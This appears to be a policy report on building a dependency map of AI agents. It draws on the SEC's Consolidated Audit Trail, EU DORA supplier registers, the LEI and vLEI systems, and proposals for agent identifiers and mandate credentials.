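Lists of suppliers and customers would show that vendor V depends on model M, but not how heavily V uses M or what happened in the minutes before a failure. To learn more, an authority could collect a record of every call, or only totals, such as the number of calls each agent makes and each model receives. US securities regulators chose the full record for their Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers orders and trades in stocks and options across all US exchanges. Its history shows how much such detail costs and which questions require it.

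### From the flash crash to the CAT

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by around 9% in 30 minutes, according to CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023). It soon recovered most of the loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took nearly five months to publish a joint report on this "flash crash". According to a 2026 letter from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, the SEC later concluded that the available data was not good enough to reconstruct the order books, which list the orders waiting to trade.

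Most of the records existed, but in separate places. FINRA ran an audit trail of brokers' orders called OATS, which received nothing directly from the exchanges and left out options. FINRA had to get each exchange's records under a separate agreement and convert them to a common form. Regulators could also ask brokers for details of trades through "electronic blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades and left out every order that a trader had cancelled or changed.

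The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) proposed a single system to replace this patchwork. The SEC issued it on 26 May, less than three weeks after the crash, so the idea probably predated the crash. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in November 2016. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in operation, 14 years after the crash.

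SEC and CFTC staff traced the crash to a mutual fund's automated sale of about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. Even now, the CAT would not record that sale, because it does not cover futures. A record of agents' calls to models would similarly miss the origin of a problem that began at a payment service.

### How the CAT links an order's events

Suppose an investor asks a broker to sell 1,000 shares. The broker reports the order under its own code, then sends it to a second broker with a routing code. Both brokers report the routing code, and the second also reports its own code for the order. The same thing happens when the second broker sends the order to an exchange. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the audit trail, links reports with matching codes and gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*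 (2026) calls this a "daisy chain approach". It lets regulators follow an order from the first broker to the final trade or cancellation.

If the second broker reports late or garbles the routing code, the two brokers' records can't be linked. The order then looks like two separate orders, one that disappears at the first broker and another that starts at the second with no known source. The timetable allows a few days to correct these errors.

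| Deadline (US Eastern time) | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., 1 day after the trade | Brokers and exchanges report |
| Noon, 1 day after | FINRA CAT sends back the errors it has found |
| 8 a.m., 2 days after | Regulators can see the raw data |
| 8 a.m., 3 days after | Brokers and exchanges resubmit corrected records |
| 8 a.m., 6 days after | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

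A half-hour crash would be over long before regulators could see any of this, so the CAT cannot warn them of one. It can help them explain a crash afterward and punish anyone who caused it illegally.

The accuracy of the data is harder to establish. Before FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, it required that brokers' CAT records have an error rate of no more than 5% on arrival and 2% after correction, over at least 180 days. But in April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT as a whole should have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one. The CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, so a 1% error rate would have meant more than 1.5 trillion faulty records.

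Some links are missing because firms never recorded them. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one large order. If it keeps the customers' orders and the large order in separate systems, there may be no automatic link between them. The SEC has excused brokers in this position from reporting the link until January 2028. Agents could create the same gap. If vendor V's agent bundled requests from firms 3, 4 and 5 into one call to model M, a trace of firm 3's request would end at V unless V had recorded which requests went into the bundle.

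### Ten times the expected volume

In 2016, the SEC expected the CAT to process 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. It actually processed 109 trillion in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. One reason is options trading, where firms' computers constantly post and replace the prices at which they will buy or sell. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

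The SEC had also expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was above $248 million, more than four times as much. Yet that budget works out at about $1.60 per million records, based on the previous year's volume, compared with about $3.80 in the 2016 estimates. The SEC's main mistake seems to have been underestimating the number of records, which it did not control. The number of calls agents make could grow in the same way, since no person has to start each one.

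The SEC and the exchanges have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026. The operator may now delete most data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. It also has more time to link records, and spending is capped. In January 2026, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report certain non-binding replies to requests for a price, because it decided the information was not worth the cost of collecting.

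These figures cover only the central system. Brokers and exchanges also pay to prepare and correct their reports, and in 2026 the SEC was still asking them how much they spent.

### The fight over control and funding

The 2012 rule made the exchanges and FINRA build and run the CAT together, with one vote each. But many exchanges belong to the same parent companies. By June 2026, four groups controlled 21 of the 28 votes, and as few as two groups could block a major decision, according to FINRA. Brokers had no vote, and FINRA had only one, although it oversees the brokers that handle the 40% or more of stock trading done off the exchanges.

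FINRA blames this arrangement for slow and costly decisions, but it also attributes much of the expense to requirements the SEC had set. The SEC could ask for more detail without paying for it from its own budget. An authority that made model providers pay for a central record of agents' calls would have the same weak incentive to limit that record.

The exchanges at first paid for the CAT with loans to the company that owns it. In 2023, the SEC approved a plan to charge fees to exchanges and brokers, and the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group sued. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that a federal appeals court struck down the plan in July 2025 but put its ruling on hold so the SEC could carry out an economic analysis. In March 2026, the SEC approved a new plan that splits the CAT's cost for each trade equally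 among the exchange side, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged that plan in court within days. The plan is temporary, since brokers' fees end after March 2028.

In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC reopened the whole design and asked whether to abolish the CAT. *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that the release drew hundreds of comments. According to FTF News, SEC chair Paul Atkins announced in August that the agency would prepare to take over the system, and said the change would probably not be complete until late 2027.

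The formal proposal followed on 20 November. The SEC would repeal the 2012 rule, take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). After a long review, the SEC wants to keep recording every order but change who runs and pays for the CAT.

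### What the detail made possible

The best case for full detail is spoofing, a kind of fraud in which a trader places orders they plan to cancel, to make other traders think that demand is higher or lower than it is. A list of completed trades cannot reveal spoofing, because the false orders never become trades. Totals would not help much either, since honest traders also cancel many orders. An investigator needs to see who placed and cancelled each order, and when, often on several exchanges.

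FINRA uses the CAT to look for spoofing, insider trading and other abuses, and to decide which brokers to examine. It says it now has to ask brokers for less data. Before the system was finished, its data was already informing new rules and helping staff to study how well brokers carried out customers' orders, according to *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model* (Lizarraga, 2023), by an SEC commissioner at the time. FINRA writes that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud. That is plausible, but FINRA is a main user of the system and the parent of the company that runs it. A count of cases that investigators could not have solved without the CAT would be stronger evidence.

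*Government in the Dark*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, calls the SEC's use of the data in major rulemaking "very problematic". SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* also criticises large cost overruns and "insular decision making", but it recommends that the SEC take over the CAT rather than close it.

The CAT replaced OATS but not electronic blue sheets. In 2016, the SEC expected brokers to report the same information twice for no more than two and a half years, but blue sheets are still in use, partly because the SEC removed customers' names and addresses from the CAT over privacy concerns. A regulator who wants to know who placed a suspicious order must again ask the broker.

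### What totals hide

Totals would be far cheaper to collect, but very different networks can have the same totals. Suppose agents A and B each make 100 calls an hour, and tools X and Y each receive 100. A could be sending all its calls to X and B all its calls to Y, or each agent could be splitting its calls evenly between the two tools.

| Pattern | A to X | A to Y | B to X | B to Y | If X fails |
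|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | A and B each lose half their calls |
| One tool each | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | A loses every call and B loses none |

Which pattern is safer depends on how many failed calls an agent can tolerate. If agents can keep working when half their calls fail, losing X stops neither agent under the even split, but it stops A when each agent relies on one tool. If agents need at least 60% of their calls to succeed, losing X stops both agents under the even split and only A when each relies on one tool.

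With two agents and two tools, there is only one unknown. Once the authority knows how many calls A makes to X, it can work out the other three numbers by subtracting from the totals. With n agents and m tools, the number of unknowns is (n − 1) × (m − 1). For 1,000 agents and 200 tools, that is 999 × 199, or 198,801.

US regulators already receive totals of this kind. The company that settles US stock trades produces a daily report of the number and volume of trades each member made in each stock. The SEC says that such reports usually serve only to narrow down which firms to ask for more information.

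### Rebuilding a network from totals

Bank supervisors have tried to get around this problem with statistics. They often knew each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not which bank had lent to which. Two methods of estimating the missing links make opposite assumptions.

The maximum entropy method spreads the lending as evenly as the totals allow. Applied to agents, it estimates the calls from A to X by multiplying A's total by X's total and dividing by the number of all calls:

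100 × 100 / 200 = 50.

It therefore always produces the even split. The minimum density method looks for the fewest links that could account for the totals, so it assigns each agent one tool. But it cannot determine whether A uses X and B uses Y, or the other way round.

*Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) compared maximum entropy estimates with the actual loans between Italian banks. The estimates tended to understate how far one bank's failure would spread, but in some conditions they overstated it, depending on the pattern of loans, the banks' capital and how much lenders could recover. The same reversal occurs with agents A and B, where the safer pattern depends on how many lost calls an agent can survive.

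In *Filling in the Blanks*, Anand, Craig and von Peter (2015) tried both methods on the German interbank market. Maximum entropy understated contagion and minimum density overstated it, so they suggested using the two results as the ends of a range. A larger comparison, *The Missing Links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2018), tested several methods on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. How the methods ranked depended partly on whether they were judged on finding the right links or on estimating their size.

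A range could be good enough for a rough stress test, but a regulator could not use it to identify which firms to call during an outage. Minimum density may also work less well for agents because it assumes that links are costly to maintain. That makes sense for banks, which must check each borrower, but an agent can add another tool through the Model Context Protocol at little cost.

The estimates improve greatly if the authority also knows which links exist. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents uses five of the 200 tools, and firms report those 5,000 links along with the totals. If the links join all the agents and tools into one network, the number of unknowns falls from 198,801 to 3,801. But a firm that can list its agents' tools can usually also count the calls to each one, which would remove the need to estimate.

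### Counting calls between pairs of organisations

An authority could ask for hourly call counts for each pair of organisations. Each row would list the calling organisation, the called organisation, the hour, the number of calls and the number that failed.

In the previous section's example, a million agents each make 100 calls a day, for a total of 100 million. Suppose that 10,000 organisations run those agents and that each organisation calls 20 others. That makes 200,000 pairs, and one row per pair per hour comes to at most 4.8 million rows a day, about a twentieth of the number of calls. If the agents made ten times as many calls, a full record would grow to a billion rows a day, but the hourly counts would still need no more than 4.8 million. An authority that collected counts would therefore avoid the kind of growth that disrupted the CAT's budget, although separate rows for each model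 version would add to the total.

Counts would show that V relies on M, how heavily, and when the calls between them began to fail. They would not link one call to the next, so if M gave V a harmful answer, they could not show whether V had passed it to firm 3, 4 or 5. The mistaken flight booking described earlier would be counted as a successful call. An hourly count is also the same whether 3,600 calls arrive one per second or all within a minute, so it would hide a sudden burst that might have brought the tool down.

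### Reporting only the largest dependencies

The SEC has a rule of this type for large traders. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register and give each of their brokers an identification number. Brokers must also watch for large traders who have not registered. A trade group told the SEC that this monitoring does not work well, because a broker cannot see what its customer trades through other brokers.

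Agents would raise the opposite problem, with many small users of a single supplier. Suppose firms had to report only tools that they called more than 10,000 times a day. If 100 firms each made 9,000 calls a day to the same tool, it would handle 900,000 calls a day without appearing in any report. The threshold should therefore apply to the total number of calls a tool receives, and the tool's operator should report it.

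The number of calls an agent makes to a service is a poor guide to how much the agent depends on it. An agent might check its permissions with a security service once each morning and be unable to do anything all day if that call fails.

### Taking a sample

A sample of 1% of calls would require little data and would give good estimates for busy links. If an agent calls a tool 1,000 times a day, the chance that a random sample misses the link is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it makes only ten calls, the chance of missing it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Sampling is therefore a bad way to find dependencies that are rarely used but vital.

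Random samples can be a good way to study chains of calls, but only if every firm keeps records of the same tasks. Suppose a task involves five calls and a different firm records each one. If each firm picked its own 1% at random, the chance of keeping all five records would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Firms can instead choose by the random code that travels with the request. If every firm keeps the tasks whose code ends in 00, they will all keep the same 1%. To stop a firm from avoiding those codes for tasks it would rather hide, the authority could announce the chosen ending a day later, if firms kept all their records until then.

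### Leaving the full record with firms

Firms could also keep the complete records themselves and hand over the relevant part when asked, as brokers do with electronic blue sheets. Brokers must keep some of the records for six years and answer requests within ten business days.

That would be far too slow for an outage, and a chain of suppliers would make it slower. An investigator might have to learn from the deployer that it used V, then learn from V that it used M, and then ask M's developer what went wrong. At ten business days per answer, this would take six weeks.

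Hourly counts would remove most of the delay, because the authority would already know the likely path and could ask all three companies at once. The requests could also be automatic. Industry groups have proposed such a system for the CAT. A regulator would send the code attached to a suspicious order, and the broker would return the customer's details.

Collecting hourly counts while firms keep the full records looks like the best choice for agents. The counts would be enough to find who depends on a failing supplier, and investigators would need individual calls only in the few cases where they had to trace an error. The regulator could check the counts against a small sample of complete tasks. But firms would have to use the same codes and record formats from the start, or their records would be as hard to combine as the exchanges' were in 2010. The arrangement would also fail if a firm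 lost its records in the incident under investigation, so the largest model providers and agent vendors should keep a recent copy on systems that do not depend on their own.

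## What do financial supervisors already collect about technology suppliers?

EU financial firms already report information about which services would suffer if their link to a technology supplier failed. Hourly call counts would show only how heavily one company uses another. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of information, which lists all their contracts with technology suppliers. The register is probably the closest thing to a working dependency map of a whole industry.

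### Following a chatbot through the register

The register has separate tables for the firms it covers, their contracts, their suppliers and the business functions that each service supports. Shared codes link the tables, so a supervisor can start from a supplier and find the functions that rely on it.

Firms mark each function as critical or not. A function is critical if disrupting it would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or ability to meet its legal obligations.

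Another table ranks the companies in each supply chain. The company that signed the contract with the bank has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, and their subcontractors have rank 3. Each subcontractor's row identifies the company it serves, so supervisors can read the table as a list of arrows in a dependency graph.

Suppose a bank buys a customer service chatbot from vendor V. V runs the chatbot on cloud company C's computers and rents model M from its developer, which runs M on a second cloud, D. The full chain would have four rows:

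| Supplier | Rank | Company served |
|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | The bank |
| C | 2 | V |
| M's developer | 2 | V |
| D | 3 | M's developer |

The bank may not have to report all four. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2956, which sets the register's format, firms list subcontractors only where they underpin a service that supports a critical function. If the bank decides that the chatbot doesn't support a critical function, because customers can still phone, it can list only V. Even for a critical function, the bank relies on V to name V's suppliers.

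Even the full chain would not identify the model. The rows list companies and types of service, and the regulation's 19 service types include cloud software and data analysis but not AI models. A supervisor could see M's developer in the table without learning that it supplies a model, or which version. If V had downloaded a free model and run it on C's computers, V would have no contract with the developer, and the table would probably have no row for the developer.

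### The 2024 trial

In the summer of 2024, the European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets in the EU, tested the register with volunteer firms. According to their *ESAs workshop on DORA dry run lessons learnt and data quality* (2024), 1,039 firms took part. The authorities discarded 92 registers that failed basic technical checks, such as having the right file names, and analysed the other 947, which listed about 25,000 contracts with about 10,000 suppliers.

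Only 6.5% of the 947 registers passed all 116 quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five, and the worst failed 43. One check can fail on hundreds of rows, so a low number of failed checks can be misleading. On average, a bank's register had about 11,000 data points and 217 failures, a failure rate of 1.9%, compared with 3.3% for insurers.

The most common fault was missing information, especially the identifiers of suppliers and their parent companies. Supervisors need these codes to count how many firms rely on the same supplier. If one bank buys from a cloud company's Irish subsidiary and another from its Dutch one, the parent's code links the two. The second most common fault was invalid legal entity identifiers (LEIs), which were, surprisingly, more common for the financial firms themselves than for their suppliers.

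Some of the faults were in the checks. The authorities had told firms to repeat an entry if a supplier stored data in several places, but one check treated the repetition as an error. They removed that check from the published results. Another check required a parent company's identifier even when the supplier was itself the parent, so some of the identifiers marked as missing were never needed.

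Firms took part in the trial on a best-efforts basis and could not resubmit, so the results are a poor guide to the quality of later registers. The trial was mainly useful because the authorities could correct their instructions and checks before reporting became compulsory. EU derivatives regulators had made such corrections only after their reporting became compulsory.

The European Commission also made a late change that let firms identify a supplier registered in the EU by its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) or its European Unique Identifier (EUID), a code based on national business registers. Firms were supposed to give both if available, but the field for the second code was optional, so one supplier can appear under different codes in two banks' registers. Another late change dropped the requirement to keep expired contracts in the register. A bank's current register therefore may not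 show who supplied its chatbot a year ago, although authorities can compare the copies they collected earlier.

### The first list of critical suppliers

For the first official collection, national authorities had to send in registers showing contracts as of 31 March 2025. Every required field now had to be filled, and any missing value would trigger a request to resubmit. From 2026, the registers are due at the end of March and show contracts as of the previous 31 December. On that timetable, EU supervisors facing an outage in November 2026 would have had central data more than ten months old. National authorities can ask a firm for its current register, but that takes time when many firms are affected.

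Incident reports collected under DORA needed heavy cleaning in the first year. About 15% of the major technology incidents that firms notified in 2025 had no final report by the cutoff date, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the authorities had to harmonise identifiers before they could analyse the rest. Incident reports are separate from the registers, so this is only weak evidence that the registers had similar problems.

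The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) used the registers to choose the suppliers that the EU would oversee directly. They considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, the critical functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published that November, named 19 companies. It included no stand-alone AI model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but it included units of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to AI models through their clouds. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud has its contract with Microsoft, and its register may not list OpenAI. The absence of model developers from the list is therefore weak evidence that financial firms do not depend on them. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk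 managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, also reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even after designation.

### The UK makes suppliers draw their own maps

The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must map the resources it needs to deliver its most important services, including the outside companies it relies on.

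In the chatbot example, that duty would fall on M's developer if the Treasury designated that developer. The developer's map would have to include cloud D, which the bank may never have heard of, but it would not include the bank, which reaches M only through V. The UK and EU approaches therefore work best together, with the bank naming V and the developer naming D.

### What authorities ask about AI

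The DORA register has no field that marks a service as AI, and authorities elsewhere mostly learn about AI by asking firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, studied how they do this in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), using 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

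Authorities most often collected data by surveying financial firms, and next most often through research using public data such as job advertisements and patents. Slightly more than half of the surveys were voluntary, so firms with something to hide could decline to take part. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. The surveys rarely included AI suppliers.

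Firms also interpreted the questions differently. Some that had bought and then modified a model called it a third-party model, while others said they had developed it internally. A bank that adapted M could therefore report no outside dependence.

The FSB considered the surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources. In 2024, third parties had implemented 33% of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three leading model providers made up 44% of those named, up from 18%. This suggests growing concentration, but it measures how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it. A firm that used a model through another vendor could also have named that vendor instead of the model's provider.

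To improve on this, the FSB proposed indicators that authorities could collect. The DORA register can supply parts of several of them:

| Question | Proposed indicator | What the DORA register can add |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI comes from outside? | Share of AI applications implemented by third parties | Outside contracts, with no mark for AI |
| Does it matter? | Number of critical third-party AI applications | Which functions are critical and which suppliers support them |
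| Do firms share suppliers? | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or a closely connected group | Suppliers and their parents, but not models |
| Could firms switch? | Cost and time of switching | Each firm's own rating of how replaceable the supplier is |

The FSB also suggested counting how many firms use each popular pre-trained model, because firms with similar models may react to markets in similar ways. The register can't supply this count, which could help identify shared risks. Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption*, which the European Central Bank (ECB) published in November 2026, found that shared AI technology can expose firms to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses M to score loans and another uses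 it to detect fraud, the register lists two different functions and may show no connection between them.

### Generative AI suppliers

The FSB's case study of generative AI divides the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It found that chips are the most concentrated layer. Most financial firms deal with chipmakers only through cloud companies.

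Some companies operate in several layers. In the chatbot example, C, D and the developer of M could all belong to one technology group. The register would then list three suppliers even though one company's failure could stop the chatbot, and only correct parent identifiers would reveal that the three belong to the same group. Buying every layer from one group can be cheaper and faster, but it makes switching harder.

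Authorities had made more progress counting these relationships than judging how important they were. Those that asked which AI services were critical mostly relied on firms' own assessments. The FSB found little evidence that any authority had examined in depth whether firms could replace their AI suppliers. It also warned that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract but still create a dependency. The same is true of open-source software, and a firm that finds a serious bug in it has little recourse.

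### How far a contract register could serve for agents

Suppose firms 3, 4 and 5 in the six-agent example are EU banks. All three would list V, but each would have to list M's developer only if V's agent supported a critical function. That condition may exclude many current uses, since firms in the 2024 UK survey rated only about 16% of third-party AI uses as highly important to their business.

A supervisor who combines the registers can recover some of the missing links. If one of the banks reports that V relies on M's developer, the supervisor can suspect that the other two depend on M as well. Suppose each customer of V has a 16% chance of reporting the link, independently of the others. With three customers, the chance that at least one reports it is

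1 − 0.84³ = 0.41, or 41%.

With 20 customers, the chance rises to 97%. So a combined register should be better at revealing the suppliers behind a popular agent than those behind an obscure one, which suits a supervisor looking for widespread risks. The real chances are probably lower, because banks are likely to classify similar services in the same way. If they all made the same choice, the chance would stay at 16% however many customers V had. V might also use different models for different customers, so the supervisor's guess about the other banks could be wrong.

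The register is therefore a good starting point for working out whom a supplier's failure might affect. It is much less useful when a particular model version has a flaw, because contracts don't show which version handled a firm's request. Firms also report the annual cost of each supplier in the register, but spending is a poor measure of dependence because a vital model may be free.

An authority could easily fix some of these gaps by adding a field that marks AI services and a row for any model or tool that a firm knowingly uses without a contract. Model versions change too often for a yearly register, so vendors and model providers would still have to report them separately, as described earlier.

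Firms would also need to use the same name for each free model, or the new rows could not be combined. The LEI and the EUID do not solve this because they identify companies, and one company may offer dozens of models.

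## How can an agent and the organisation behind it be identified?

The legal entity identifier (LEI) is already a shared code for companies, and EU firms use it in both swap reports and registers of technology suppliers. A scheme for naming agents would probably build on the LEI, because an organisation, unlike an agent, can sign contracts, answer a regulator's questions and pay fines.

### The code for organisations

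Before the 2008 crisis, banks and regulators used their own names and codes for the companies they dealt with. To add up everyone's exposure to Lehman Brothers, they first had to work out which names belonged to the Lehman group. The G20 endorsed a single global system of company codes in 2012, and the Financial Stability Board set up the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in 2014 to run it. Public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversee the system, according to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026).

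A company gets its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) from one of 40 issuers, usually for a fee. The issuer checks the company's name, address and registration number, normally against an official business register, and publishes a record that anyone can look up for free. The company must renew the record every year so that the issuer can check it again. The company must also name its parent, meaning the company whose consolidated accounts include it, or give an accepted reason for not doing so.

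The last two of the LEI's 20 characters are used to detect typing errors. To test a code, a computer replaces each letter with a number from 10 to 35, reads the result as one number and divides it by 97. A valid code leaves a remainder of 1. A random string passes only about one time in 97, but a pass does not show that the company exists or is still at its listed address.

### A near-perfect score and a million lapsed records

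The LEI system scored 99.99 out of 100 for data quality in August 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). GLEIF ran 193 types of automatic check on 3.4 million records and found fewer than 700 failures on average. But 1,195,418 of the records, or 35%, had lapsed because their owners had not renewed them. The overall renewal rate was 57.1%, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026).

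Both results can be true because the checks mostly test whether a record is complete, well formed and consistent. Suppose a company moves from Tallinn to Riga in March and does not renew its LEI in June. Its record still lists the Tallinn address, which is correctly formatted and in the same country as the listed business register. The issuer correctly marks the record as lapsed. The record can therefore pass the checks with the wrong address. GLEIF's timeliness score, based on two checks, was a perfect 100 in a month when more than a third of records had lapsed.

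Nobody has recently confirmed a lapsed record, though it may still be correct. A lapse doesn't usually mean that the company has closed. GLEIF listed 3,157,150 organisations as active. That number plus the number of lapsed records exceeds the total number of records by about 936,000, so at least that many lapsed records belong to organisations listed as active. Many companies may have needed a code for a single trade or filing and seen no reason to keep paying for it.

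Anyone who spots an error can challenge a record. Issuers closed 3,990 challenges in August and updated the data in 2,750 of those cases, or 69%. GLEIF's summary gives around 80%, which its own table does not support. Either figure suggests that users find many errors that the automatic checks miss.

The ownership data has a similar weakness. GLEIF counts parent information as complete for 94% of records, but only 141,155 records, about 4%, have a parent relationship. Most of the others count as complete because the company gave a reason for not naming a parent. The reason is often valid, since a family-owned company may have no parent company. But if two cloud providers and a model developer in the earlier chatbot example belonged to one group, a supervisor could easily miss the connection.

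An authority that used LEIs in an agent register should store the date an issuer last checked each record and ask firms to renew lapsed codes before they report. It would also need to ask firms directly about their ownership.

### Four things an identifier can name

An LEI names an organisation, but "the agent" can mean at least three other things. Vendor V from the six-agent example sells one agent to firms 3, 4 and 5:

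| Thing named | Example | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible organisation | V, or firm 3 | Finding who must answer for the agent |
| Agent product | V's customer service agent | Finding every firm that uses it |
| Version | The release V issued in May | Finding who has a particular flaw |
| Running instance | The copy handling one refund at firm 3 | Tracing or stopping one task |

The first row has two possible answers because V built the agent and firm 3 deployed it. A register therefore needs separate fields for the builder and the deployer. Products are few and change slowly, so V could number its own products and attach the numbers to its LEI. Versions need more detailed records, which a later section covers.

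Running instances are much harder to identify. Software usually proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who can read the program's files can often copy both the program and its key. The copy then passes every test the original would. Protected hardware can reduce this risk. Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to GLEIF's payments paper, keeps the keys in such hardware and lets the AI model only propose actions. A malicious web page that tricks the model cannot make it reveal a key, because the model never has one.

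Instances may also last only seconds. If the million agents in the earlier example each started ten sub-agents a day, a central register would need ten million new entries daily. The LEI system issued 26,468 new codes in all of August. The companies that run the agents therefore have to issue instance identifiers themselves, automatically and without applying to a central office.

Sub-agents also complicate identification. Suppose the travel assistant creates a sub-agent to compare hotels. If the sub-agent uses the assistant's identifier, a hotel's website cannot tell the two apart. If the sub-agent has its own identifier, someone has to record which agent created it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a debate on this at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.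 Participants discussed OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. OAuth's users have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it.

### Agent IDs that carry information

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs, as a way to learn where and how people use agents. A basic identifier would let a website recognise that its visitor is an agent. A fuller one could also include details of the system and the people responsible for it.

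*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the agent could use the ID to look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. The paper explores a version in which the IDs are issued by the companies that deploy the systems, which would presumably also withdraw them.

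An ID of this kind proves little by itself, because another agent could present a copy of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore also discusses identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company with a legal identity. All three papers describe proposals. The designs leave open who would check that a deployer had filled in the details correctly, and an ID that listed the wrong model version by mistake would still have a valid signature.

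### Identifiers for running programs

Companies already identify running programs inside their own systems. SPIFFE is a widely used open standard for naming these programs, which engineers call workloads. When a booking agent starts, a local service checks where it is running and what software it is. If these match the company's rules, the company's identity server issues a certificate that contains the agent's name and often lasts about an hour. The agent uses a matching secret key to prove that the certificate is its own.

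Because the certificates are short-lived, much of the need to revoke them disappears. If an attacker steals a certificate and its key, the company can refuse to issue another, and the stolen one soon expires. The company can issue certificates as fast as it starts programs because no central office is involved.

The certificate proves that the company's identity server recognises the program. This helps outsiders only if they trust that server, which is why the IETF has a working group on workload identity across multiple systems. Copies of a program also often share one name, so the certificate may identify the booking service but not the copy that bought the wrong ticket.

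For a dependency map, the larger gap is that the agent's certificate does not show when a remotely hosted model changes. The local service inspects only software on the company's own computers, so if the booking agent calls model M over the internet, M's developer can replace M and the certificate will look the same.

### From the organisation to the officer to the agent

GLEIF has a digital form of the LEI, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), which lets a company prove its identity and name the people who can act for it. GLEIF now proposes to extend it to agents. The chain would work as follows:

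1. GLEIF authorises certain companies to issue vLEIs.
2. One of them gives a firm a digital credential tied to its LEI.
3. An officer of the firm, such as its chief financial officer, receives a credential for that role.
4. The officer issues an "agent mandate credential" to an agent, which states what the agent may do, with whom, up to what amount and until when.

Suppose a finance chief lets an agent convert currencies up to a fixed limit. The agent sends the whole chain of credentials with each order, so it never needs the firm's bank passwords. The payment company checks every signature and confirms that the finance chief has not withdrawn the mandate and that the order is within the limit.

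This would prove more than a workload certificate does, because the payment company could trace the order to a named officer of a known firm. The first three steps exist today, but the fourth is only a proposal. GLEIF has not defined the credential's exact format, and payment companies have no standard way to check it. GLEIF has also not decided whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent or whether each sub-agent would need its own credential from a person.

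Checking the full chain for every order takes time, so a payment company might store the result and reuse it. If it reused a result for ten minutes, an agent making one payment per second could make 600 payments after the officer had withdrawn its mandate. GLEIF says further work should settle how old a stored result may be and who bears the loss from payments made between the withdrawal and the next check.

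GLEIF argues that knowing who controls an agent and what it is allowed to do could be enough for now, because agreeing on a universal identity for agents may take a long time. That is reasonable for payments, where the main question is who authorised the transaction. A dependency map needs more, because the mandate could prove that firm 3's finance chief authorised an agent without showing that V had built it or that it ran on M. GLEIF also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to prove that a running agent still has the configuration the officer approved.

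### A different name for each service

Identifiers that make agents easy to trace can do the same for their users. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline does not need to know all of this, but if the agent used the same identifier with the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three could combine their records.

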